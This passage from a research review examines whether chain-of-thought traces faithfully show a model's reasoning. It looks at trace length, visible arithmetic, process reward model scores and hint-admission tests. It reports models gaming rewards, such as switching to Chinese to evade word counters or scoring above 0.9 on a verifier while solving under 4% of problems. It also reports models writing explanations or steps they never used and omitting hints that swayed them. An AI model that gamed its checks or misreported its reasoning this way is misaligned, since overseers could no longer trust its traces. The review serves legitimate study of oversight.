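Nearly all of these studies use the accuracy of the final answer as their endpoint. Feng and colleagues say they assume a trace reflects the model's reasoning and leave the question of faithfulness to others. The results therefore don't show whether short traces, or traces with few abandoned steps, are more faithful. A long trace full of dead ends may accurately record a failed attempt, and a short, correct trace may list steps the model never used. If a developer rewarded a low failed-step fraction, a model might learn to leave dead ends out of its traces while still being influenced by them, which would improve its score but make the traces less faithful.

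Accuracy can also improve while traces become less useful to a reader. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that a model allowed to write up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, instead of 4,096, became slightly more accurate, but its mathematics and coding traces became harder to monitor. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers. That doesn't link faithfulness to accuracy, because models can end up confident in wrong answers, as Feng and colleagues found.

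Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide the most direct test of length against faithfulness. Their score measures how well a trace helps an observer predict the model's other answers. Across their 15 combinations of model and training method, the change in length had a correlation of 0.46 with the change in the score, and models that kept more of their original length tended to lose less of their score. The change in how consistently a model answered had a much stronger correlation, 0.87. One method rewarded Qwen3-8B for being briefer than in its other attempts at the same problem. It shortened the traces by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Olmo3-7B, trained to follow length targets and given a generous one, wrote traces nearly three times as long as Qwen3-8B's shortened ones, and its score fell by 18 points.

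The same study tested whether a monitor could tell that a misleading remark had changed a model's answer to a medical question. Monitoring got worse mainly when training had shortened a model's traces far below their original length. Word count alone was a poor predictor of the monitoring score. Olmo3-7B under the tightest length target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a fixed cutoff, but Olmo3-7B's monitoring score was 0.49 and Qwen3-8B's was 0.83. A minimum length chosen for one model would therefore be unreliable for another.

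The main evidence in favour of longer traces comes from *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which applied eight methods of changing length to one model. Longer output went with more frequent mention of misleading cues (a correlation of 0.63), but with only eight methods, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

Other studies found no relationship, or found cases that showed the opposite. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that traces were about as long when a model acknowledged a hint only in its private reasoning as when it also acknowledged the hint in its answer to the user. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the match between models' expressed confidence and independent estimates of their confidence did not simply rise or fall with length. *Chain-of-Thought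 Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes questions that one version of a model declined to answer for lack of information, while a version with a budget of 64,000 tokens wrote more and invented reasons for answering yes or no.

Length is also easy to game. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, when Matt MacDermott and colleagues penalised models for using too many words, the models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because simple word counters rely on spaces and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

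A better test would repeat Feng and colleagues' design with faithfulness as the outcome, using many traces per question and judging the faithfulness of each trace separately. Those judgments would be hard to get, and some faithfulness measures become less reliable on long traces, where accurate judgments would matter most.

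## Visible arithmetic and correct-looking steps

Unlike a word count, checking the calculations in a trace takes its content into account, but a correct calculation may not be the one the model relied on. The triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm provides an example of each combination.

| | The model used the step | The model did not use the step |
|---|---|---|
| The step is correct | It works out that the third side is 13 cm, adds 13 to the other sides and answers 30 cm | It remembers the answer from a textbook and writes a derivation to go with it |
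| The step is wrong | It makes the third side 16 cm, adds 16 and answers 33 cm | It makes the third side 16 cm, but adds 13 and answers 30 cm |

The trace that ends in 33 cm is faithful because the model used what it wrote, even though any checker would mark it down. The two traces with correct steps could be identical word for word, so no check of the text alone could tell them apart.

### How a model added 36 and 59

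Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

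The model gave that answer in one word. When the researchers asked how it had reached it, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Every step is correct, but the tracing had shown that the model used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

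The example is weaker evidence against chains of thought than it first appears, because the explanation came after the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that such an explanation is a separate computation, which may not draw on the one that produced the answer. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering can use those words to produce the answer. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. A trace containing only "36 + 59 = 95" would have been accurate, though incomplete.

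Language models also have no single known method of addition to compare the written steps with. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a method similar to turning the hands of a clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for each digit position.

Anthropic's researchers also examined steps that the model wrote before its answer. When it needed the square root of 0.64, they could see it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another problem, it had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate. A user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a value it had apparently got by dividing 4 by 5. The multiplication it showed, 0.8 × 5 = 4, was arithmetically correct.

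### Training on traces that make no sense

If models benefit from traces because of what the steps mean, training them on irrelevant steps should do little good. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Some models trained only on 500,000 mazes and their solutions. Others also trained on a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored each maze. A third group trained with the records swapped, so that each one described the search of an unrelated maze.

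On new mazes of the same type, the models trained on solutions alone found a valid route 10.0% of the time. Training with correct records raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped records raised it to 83.3%, although none of the records the swapped model wrote was valid for its maze. On a different type of maze, the success rate was 89.1% with swapped records and 56.2% with correct ones.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct routes. The model that had scored 56.2% improved to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on the other type of maze, accuracy rose and validity rose slightly. In medical terms, which Valmeekam and colleagues don't use, these are two trials of one treatment in which accuracy improved both times but validity improved only once.

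It isn't clear why an irrelevant record helps, but part of the reason may be that writing anything gives a model more computation before it answers. The benefit doesn't seem to carry over to arithmetic. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap with artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check every step. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

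| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Opening scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were nearly useless on long problems and slightly worse than no trace on the rest. Their fairly good overall score comes from short problems, which a model can solve without a meaningful trace.

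The model trained on traces with scrambled openings learned to begin with a jumble of words and numbers. None of its traces passed the check, but it did as well as the model trained on correct traces. However, the jumble contained the same names and values as the original sentences, and the rest of the trace was normal, so an invalid trace can still contain most of the information the model needs.

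The model trained only on correct traces also produced invalid ones as the problems got harder. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. The checker attributed none of the 1,026 invalid traces at those three levels to a wrong calculation. It could not parse many of them, but more than half had a step that used the wrong quantity. For example, if two quantities in a problem both equal 21 and the model adds the wrong one to 18, the sum is still right, and a reader can find the error only by checking the step against the problem.

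The absence of unnecessary steps was an equally poor guide. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on such problems compute only what the question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

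Models that have already learned from ordinary text can also recover from bad examples. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted realistic errors into the worked solutions used to train a one-billion-parameter model. When every solution was corrupted, the model's accuracy on school mathematics averaged 13.8%, compared with 43.6% after training on correct solutions. (A question counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.) Reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought accuracy to about 60%, however bad the solutions had been. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was 69.3% for a model first shown just eight short examples with wrong sums, and 35.0% for a model shown none.

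Misra and colleagues conclude that worked examples mainly teach the layout of a solution, and that reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. Their results fit that conclusion, but they didn't test whether the final models' steps were valid or whether the models used them. The fall to 13.8% shows that the content of the examples mattered until the later training made up for it.

Other studies find that traces ending in a wrong answer can be useful for training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The difference may be due only to the size of the training set. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong final answers could be better training material than correct ones written by people. Both results are less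 striking than the one from the swapped mazes, because traces with wrong answers may still contain many good steps.

### How a model learns to skip its own steps

In these experiments, the researchers could check whether a step was valid but not whether the model had used it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a task small enough to test both. A tiny model sees an expression, writes one intermediate step and then gives the answer, as in

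2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The answer is 96 instead of −1 because the arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12. The researchers corrupted some training examples by replacing a number in the question, or the 18 in the step, with a random one, but left the answers unchanged.

They then measured faithfulness in two ways. The inconsistency measures count cases where the model writes a wrong step but gives the right answer:

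RIR₁ = (wrong step and right answer) / (all wrong steps)

RIR₂ = (wrong step and right answer) / (all right answers)

Suppose a model writes a wrong step on 50 of 1,000 questions, gets 40 of those 50 right anyway, and gets 800 right in total. RIR₁, the share of answers with a wrong step that are still right, is 80%, which suggests that the model hardly depends on its steps. RIR₂, the share of right answers that contain a wrong step, is only 5%.

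The researchers replaced the 18 in the model's step with a random number and had the model finish. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer stays the same. It is near 1 for a model that ignores its steps and near 0 for one that relies on them. Interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) is how far the edit shifts the model's probabilities across all possible answers, so a low value is a sign that the model ignored the step.

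Wang and colleagues define stepwise reasoning as perfect when the question doesn't help predict the answer once you know the written step. Although they don't mention it, this definition has the same form as Prentice's fourth condition, with the question in place of the treatment, the step in place of the surrogate and the answer in place of the outcome.

When few steps in the training data were corrupted, both RIR₁ and INR stayed close to zero. Both rose sharply once corruption passed a threshold that depended on how noisy the questions were. With moderate noise, a model first learned the format, then relied on its steps, then went through a period of greater uncertainty, and finally computed the answer directly from the question. A reader could not reliably have spotted this change from the text, because the model still wrote a step each time.

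Without any noise, the models used the step. This result is more surprising, because a model that computed the answer directly from the question would have fitted the training data just as well, and its traces would have looked the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, since finishing 18 − 19 takes one operation and computing the answer from the question takes two. In support of this, models trained on longer questions, where skipping the step would be harder, were more faithful.

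### Changing an intermediate value

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, made similar edits to the work of 12 ordinary language models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate work into a decision, so every edit implies one correct new decision. In RiceChem, for example, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and then gives a total. If someone changes an item from true to false, the total should fall by that item's value.

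The researchers corrected the intermediate work when it was wrong and added an error when it was right. The table shows how often a model's decision matched its own work, and how often it matched both before and after the edit. The percentages are averages across the 12 models.

| Dataset | Intermediate work | Cases | Matched before the edit | Matched before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Marks on 6–8 items | 1,233 | 63% | 46% |
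| AVeriTeC | Answers to 1–7 questions about a factual claim | 178 | 70% | 46% |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | 1,252 | 29% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | Values at 3–15 steps of a short program | 788 | 46% | 23% |

On every dataset, agreement between the work and the decision overstated how much the decision depended on the work. The largest drop for any single model was on CRUXEval, where Qwen3-235B, the biggest model, fell from 74% to 16%. It could see the program and the program's input, so it could have calculated the output without the edited steps. On RiceChem, where the total comes from the marks, the strongest models dropped only 6 to 13 percentage points.

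Ignoring a planted error isn't always a fault, since a person who noticed a wrong value in a calculation wouldn't be expected to keep using it. But noticing errors can't be the whole explanation, because models generally followed planted errors more often than corrections. This comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers could make corrections only where the model had already gone wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

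Some of the failures may also be addition errors. The gap largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the decision from the model's intermediate work. Training the models to follow edited work also helped substantially, while firmer instructions made little difference. A developer who needs the decision to follow from the steps would do better to have a program calculate it than to ask the model to be consistent.

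### Silent corrections

A model sometimes corrects its own mistakes unprompted. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) inserted numerical errors into traces and distinguished recoveries in which the model pointed out the error from those in which it continued with the right number without mentioning the error. In the second case, the model cannot have relied on the written error.

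In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unprompted cases of unfaithful reasoning. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket *y* and wrote that *y* = 2 × *y*, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote *y* = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change, and then reached the right answer.

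Barez and colleagues cite this research when they write that such errors "appear frequently in multi-step maths problems", but its results don't support that. Across five models and three collections of problems, Arcuschin and colleagues found silent corrections in 0 to 2.14% of correct responses. They reported this as a negative result and thought the models had probably memorised the answers to the affected problems. Some of the cases are also doubtful. In one, the automated judge counted as an error the model's statement that a person must stand at least one foot beyond a dragon's 1,000-foot range to be safe.

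The same researchers found better evidence of steps that only look rigorous. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which powers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* above 1. The conclusion is right, but the trace contains no such examination, and in a separate conversation the same model labelled the step invalid. Memorisation is a less likely explanation here, because the shortcuts also appeared on an exam held after the models' training data ended.

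### When written steps must carry information

The best argument for trusting written steps is that some problems are too hard to solve without them. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, so its explanation of the sum could play no part in producing the answer. When a problem needs more computation than the model can do before it starts writing, it has to use the written steps as working memory.

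The maze results show that this argument also requires success to depend on what a reader would take the trace to mean. Models trained without traces solved only 10.0% of the mazes, so some kind of trace was important. But a trace from an unrelated maze worked just as well, so success didn't depend on that meaning. The long mathematics problems support the argument much better. At 15 operations, accuracy was 98.8% with correct traces but below 25% with swapped traces or none, so the model needed text about the right problem, not just more text.

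Even there, the comparison is between models trained differently. A model trained without traces may do badly because it never learned the individual operations, which wouldn't prove that the other model uses every number it writes. A direct test would compare one model's accuracy on hard problems in three conditions: answering immediately, after its own trace, and after irrelevant text of the same length. If only the trace helped, the researchers would then change one intermediate value in it and check whether the answer changed to the one the new value implies. They would also change a value that the answer doesn't depend on, which should leave the answer unchanged.

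Passing this test would show that the model used the values the researchers changed, but the trace could still be incomplete, because a model can rely on a written sum and also on something it leaves out. The scrambled openings also suggest that a model may get useful information from text that no person could follow.

The result would also apply only to problems that this model can't solve without writing out the steps. On CRUXEval, the gap between matching before the edit and matching both times was 13 points for the smallest Qwen3 model, 42 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 58 for the largest. If developers accept visible arithmetic as evidence of faithful reasoning in one model, they should repeat the test on its successor, because the new model may no longer need to write the steps down.

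## Verifier scores

A program can check written steps only if it can parse them, and it can't parse most of what models write. Researchers train language models to score that text instead. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores to choose among several attempts at a question, to reward models in training, and to report how well a model reasons.

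### Two ways to label a step

A process reward model is trained on labelled steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), human annotators saw a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

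Human labels are expensive. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, needed only the answer key. They had a model continue from each step several times, eight in their main experiments, and checked where the continuations ended up. The soft label for a step is

continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations.

The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

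Suppose a trace for the triangle problem wrongly gives the third side as 16 cm. If three of eight continuations go back to 13 cm without acknowledging the error and answer 30 cm, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1, so the verifier learns to approve a false step. A correct opening step on a very hard problem can get 0 because the model never reaches the correct answer from it.

These labels measure the chance that a step leads to the right answer, which is how Peiyi Wang and colleagues deliberately define a step's quality. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model should instead judge whether the current step is correct, and that predicting success should be left to a value model. The chance of success also depends on which model continues from the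 step. A stronger model would recover from the 16 more often and give the step a higher label, though the step would be just as wrong.

Neither kind of label measures faithfulness. If a model writes a correct derivation that it never used, annotators will mark every step correct and nearly every continuation will reach the answer 30. Continuation labels can even be higher for less faithful traces. The false step about 16 cm gets a higher label when the continuing model ignores it than when the model uses it and answers 33.

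### From step scores to a trace score

Researchers have scored a whole trace by the minimum of its step scores, their product, or the last one. If a verifier gives four steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, the minimum is 0.4, the product is about 0.31 and the last score is 0.95. Peiyi Wang and colleagues use the minimum. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for verifiers that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for several others. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last score.

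Zhang and colleagues argue that the way step scores are combined should depend on the labels used to train the verifier. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense. If each score predicts eventual success, the last one already reflects the whole trace, and multiplying would count the same evidence several times. In their tests, the last score worked best for verifiers trained on continuations and worst for those trained on judgements of correctness.

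Another drawback of the product is that it partly measures length. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and twenty have a product of 0.36. A training method that made a model write the same argument in fewer, longer steps would raise this score without improving the argument.

### Right answers and wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues tested whether rewarding right answers was enough to produce right steps. They measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step. The best earlier trace error was 14.0%. A model that learned from right answers, with only five worked examples in its prompt, still had a trace error of 12.4%. Their best system reduced trace error to 3.4% and wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%.

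The verifier in the system that scored 3.4% had learned from final answers alone, without human step labels. The matching system with a verifier trained on step labels scored 3.8%. Both systems started by imitating solutions written by people. The scores of the answer-trained verifiers agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels they had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect this may be specific to their data set, where it is hard to get the right answer by bad reasoning. The trace errors are also rough, since the 3.4% becomes 0% if two raters must agree on a mistake and 6.8% if one is enough.

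Step labels seemed to matter more on harder problems. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels from people and found that a verifier trained on steps was clearly better at picking correct solutions than one trained on outcomes. Their system solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. Cheaper step labels brought smaller gains. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues used a verifier trained on such labels to choose among 256 attempts by a 67-billion-parameter model, it got 47.0% of competition problems right, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote.

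The trouble with choosing among attempts as a test is that it counts only the final answer. A verifier loses nothing by approving a right answer with a false step in it, and can lose by rejecting one. *ProcessBench* (2024) provides a more direct test, in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It stops at the first error because later steps are hard to mark: they may follow perfectly well from a false premise. If *a* is the verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and *b* its accuracy on those without, the score is

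F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A verifier that approves everything gets zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on three kinds of label and ran both tests on them. The first results column shows average accuracy across seven problem sets when the verifier chose among eight attempts.

| Source of labels | Examples | Accuracy choosing among 8 | F1 for first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
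| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three verifiers rank in the opposite order on the two tests. But the one-point spread in accuracy could easily be noise, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. The safer conclusion is that verifiers that differ greatly in their ability to judge steps can be almost equally good at choosing among attempts.

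The researchers also picked out 521 solutions that reached the right answer after a wrong step. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier found the error in 14% of them, and a verifier trained on Lightman's labels found it in 38%. These figures are averages over four sets of problems, one of which had only seven cases. Four of the verifiers they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so they had in effect become outcome reward models.

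To fix this, the team kept a training example only if the continuations and a language model pointed to the same first error, which discarded about 60% of the data. Verifiers trained this way reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The larger one found 58% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

Specialised verifiers have improved only modestly since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a new verifier with 14 billion parameters. That is a good score for its size, but it is below that of the Qwen team's larger model from nearly two years earlier, and well below the 87.9 of o1-mini, a general OpenAI model from 2024 that was only given a prompt. Newer general models probably do better.

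GPRM's main innovation is that, when judging a step, it also reads the steps that come after it. In one analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the verifier mislocated the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that turned out to be useful. Using later steps makes sense for models that explore and backtrack, but it also means that the verdict on a step can change if the model continues differently.

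### When the score becomes the reward

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that step scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on a standard set of competition problems, and less well on harder sets. Agrawal and colleagues also tested the scores as a training reward. They trained two small models using the product of the step scores from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter verifier as the only reward. The smaller model then got 31% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 71% after training on correct answers. The larger model was almost unaffected, at 92% either way.

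They also tracked training on problems that the model had consistently failed. The verifier's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed near zero. That share stayed near zero under every other method too, so it is weak evidence against the verifier. Scores from a different verifier on the same work are stronger evidence. The trained model's solutions averaged 0.51 from the verifier used in training and 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*. Under the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. *Math-Shepherd* judges steps poorly, as the Qwen results show, but the gap between 0.51 and 0.03 is hard to explain unless the model had learned to produce features that the first verifier in particular scores highly.

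The proposed method rewards right answers whenever some attempts succeed and some fail, and uses step scores only when every attempt fails. With this method, the small model got 72% of the school problems right. Adding the same rule to the product reward brought accuracy back up to 71%, so most of the earlier loss came from letting step scores override the answer key.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result. Models trained on verifier scores earned over 0.9 out of 1 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems. These papers don't use medical terms, but their results follow the same pattern as the heart-rhythm drugs. The score was correlated with correctness among ordinary solutions, but an intervention that raised the score did not also raise correctness.

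A model can also satisfy a verifier with sentences that are true but useless. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded sentences that were supported by a supplied document, and the model learned to write ones that contributed nothing to the answer. A penalty for uninformative steps had to be added.

Step rewards do sometimes work. *GRACE* (2026) also rewarded steps that stick to a supplied document. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on task performance alone lowered the share of such steps, from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding the step reward improved both task performance and adherence to the document, and larger models also gained. One judge was a Qwen model, like the verifier that supplied the reward, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that evaluating a model with the same family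 of judge that trained it is circular. The other judge's result is more convincing because that judge was a Gemma model from Google.

Both papers use "faithful" to mean true to the document. A step can be true to the document and play no part in the answer, so the improvement may not extend to faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning. The closest evidence is a 2025 finding by Chua and Evans, reported in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that models trained with rewards for the whole trace preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones. However, they tested only whether a trace mentioned a cue that had influenced the answer.

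### What a score adds to what you already know

A verifier's scores might not be worth computing even if they correlate with faithfulness. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 traces, half have right answers. Of those, 80% are faithful, compared with 40% of the traces with wrong answers. The verifier mostly grades the answer, giving high scores to 90% of the traces with right answers and 10% of those with wrong ones. Within each group, its scores are unrelated to faithfulness.

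| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 450 traces, 360 faithful | 50 traces, 40 faithful |
| Wrong answer | 50 traces, 20 faithful | 450 traces, 180 faithful |
| All | 500 traces, 380 faithful (76%) | 500 traces, 220 faithful (44%) |

High-scoring traces are faithful more often than low-scoring ones, 76% of the time against 44%. But whatever the score, 80% of traces with right answers are faithful and 40% of those with wrong answers are, so the score adds no information about faithfulness once we know whether the answer is right. The AUC, which is the chance of ranking a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one, is 0.67 for the score alone, 0.71 for the answer key alone, and 0.71 for the two together.

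Psychologists call the missing quality incremental validity. Lee Sechrest argued in 1963 that a new test should improve on predictions from the information people already have. Yan and colleagues applied this standard to scores for the work of AI agents. If *T* is the visible result, *C* the cost of the run, *S* the score and *E* the outcome that matters, the quantity they want is

AUC(*T*, *C*, *S*) − AUC(*T*, *C*),

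where each term is the accuracy with which a statistical model predicts *E* from the variables in brackets.

The agents were three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each agent received Python software with an unfixed bug and a description of the bug, and had up to 14 actions to write a test that would catch it. A useful test fails on the buggy code and passes once someone fixes the bug. The agents' work on 158 tasks from seven software projects produced 1,255 records.

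The visible result came from running each test once on the buggy code. Of the 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed, as it should, 186 produced one that passed, 232 produced one that would not run, and 115 produced no test. The hidden outcome required the real fix, which neither agents nor judges saw in the main comparison. A test counted as good if it passed twice on the fixed code and still failed after an unrelated change to the software. Of the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, 208 met this standard, so a developer who trusted a test because it failed there would have been right 29% of the time.

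Five judges then rated every record from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether the test was specific to the bug. The judges were prompted language models rather than trained process reward models, and the score was their average rating. Yan and colleagues tested the statistical model on projects it had not been fitted to, which is a stricter check of its predictions.

| Judge | AUC of score alone | Added to result and cost | Added to result, cost and counts |
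|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | +0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning before it scored | 0.700 | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.020 |

Each of the five judges did better than chance on its own, so a paper that reported only this could have presented all five as working measures. The visible result and the cost, which the developer already has for free, together reached 0.826 without a judge. Only the largest judge clearly improved on that, raising it to 0.876 (95% interval for the gain, 0.013 to 0.095). Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason before scoring made its score a better predictor on its own but added nothing detectable to the visible result and the cost.

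The threshold appears in more than one family of models. Gemma-3-27B added 0.049, while smaller Gemma models added almost nothing. Total size alone doesn't explain the threshold, because a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion at a time added just 0.010.

### Can simple counts replace the judge?

The last column of the table shows the results after adding eight simple facts about each run to the baseline, including how many files the agent read, how many searches and test runs it made, and how long its test was. With these added, the largest judge's contribution fell from 0.050 to 0.020 (interval −0.001 to 0.048). Yan and colleagues conclude that simple counts capture most of what the judge adds, and advise developers to log them.

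The underlying figures make that doubtful. If the counts carried the same information as the judge's score, adding them to the baseline should have raised it from 0.826 well towards the 0.876 reached with the judge's score, but it rose only to 0.827. Adding the counts to the model that included the judge's score lowered it from 0.876 to 0.847. Extra variables can do this when good outcomes are scarce, and 91% of the 208 good tests came from two projects. The counts may therefore have made the model worse at using the judge's score without making that score redundant. Logging the counts still takes little effort, but these data don't show that they can replace a judge.

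The average gain was 0.050, but it varied widely between agents. The judge added 0.110 for the weakest agent and only 0.020 and 0.012 for the others, with intervals that included zero. It had more to contribute for the weakest agent because the visible result and cost predicted that agent's hidden outcome poorly (an AUC of 0.652, compared with more than 0.83 for the others). Similarly, among the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, where the visible result can't help, the score raised the AUC from 0.644 to 0.746. Among them, 42% of the tests with above-median scores were good, compared with 17% of the rest.

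The score seems useful mainly for flagging bad work. A developer who rejected half of all runs would keep 97% of the good tests with the judge's score added to the prediction, compared with 93% without it. The score was almost useless for choosing the best of several attempts at the same task, which is how developers most often use process reward models.

### Telling the judge the result

Yan and colleagues also had the largest judge score the same records after telling it the visible result. Its AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831. This gain of 0.103 was twice what the judge had added to the baseline without knowing the result. A developer comparing the two AUCs would think the informed judge was much better at assessing the agent's work.

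Most of the improvement was no use to anyone who could see the result, because the judge mainly repeated what was already in the baseline of visible result and cost. It added 0.056 AUC to that baseline when told the result, and 0.050 when not told. The researchers had expected showing the judge the real fix to be the more dangerous leak, but it changed the judge's AUC by only 0.016. That difference could be due to chance, and so could the effect of hiding the output of the agent's tools.

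Leaks like this are common in work on reasoning traces. The annotators in Uesato and colleagues' study could see a reference solution. Continuation labels are based entirely on outcomes. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) give their trained verifier the correct answer before it marks the steps. In their main result, models score up to 5.8 out of 10 for answers but at most 5.14 when a separate step-based score is included, which they take as a sign that answers overstate reasoning ability. That step-based score also deducts marks for having more or fewer steps than the reference solution, so part of the gap may only reflect a difference in writing style.

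Showing a judge the answer can help it find real mistakes. But to validate a measure of faithfulness, researchers should withhold the answer from the judge, or at least check what the score adds once correctness is known. The score from the hypothetical verifier that mostly graded the answer would add little.

The hidden outcome in Yan and colleagues' study is the quality of a software test, and an agent can write an excellent test while giving a false account of how it arrived at it. The rest of their design could be adapted to faithfulness fairly easily, with the correctness of the answer as the visible result and the length of the trace as the measure of resources used. The hidden outcome would be harder to adapt, because someone would have to establish which traces were faithful without relying on the text that the verifier had read. If another language model judged faithfulness by reading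 the same traces, both it and the verifier could accept a well-written derivation that played no part in producing the answer, and the verifier would appear to have passed.

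## Whether the trace admits to using a hint

A judge that only reads a trace cannot tell what the model relied on. The hint test therefore adds a misleading suggestion to a question. If the answer changes to match the suggestion, the experimenter knows that the suggestion influenced the model and checks whether the trace mentions it.

### How the test works

Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. They keep only the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option, and count how many of those traces mention the hint:

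admission rate = traces that mention the hint / answers that moved to the hint.

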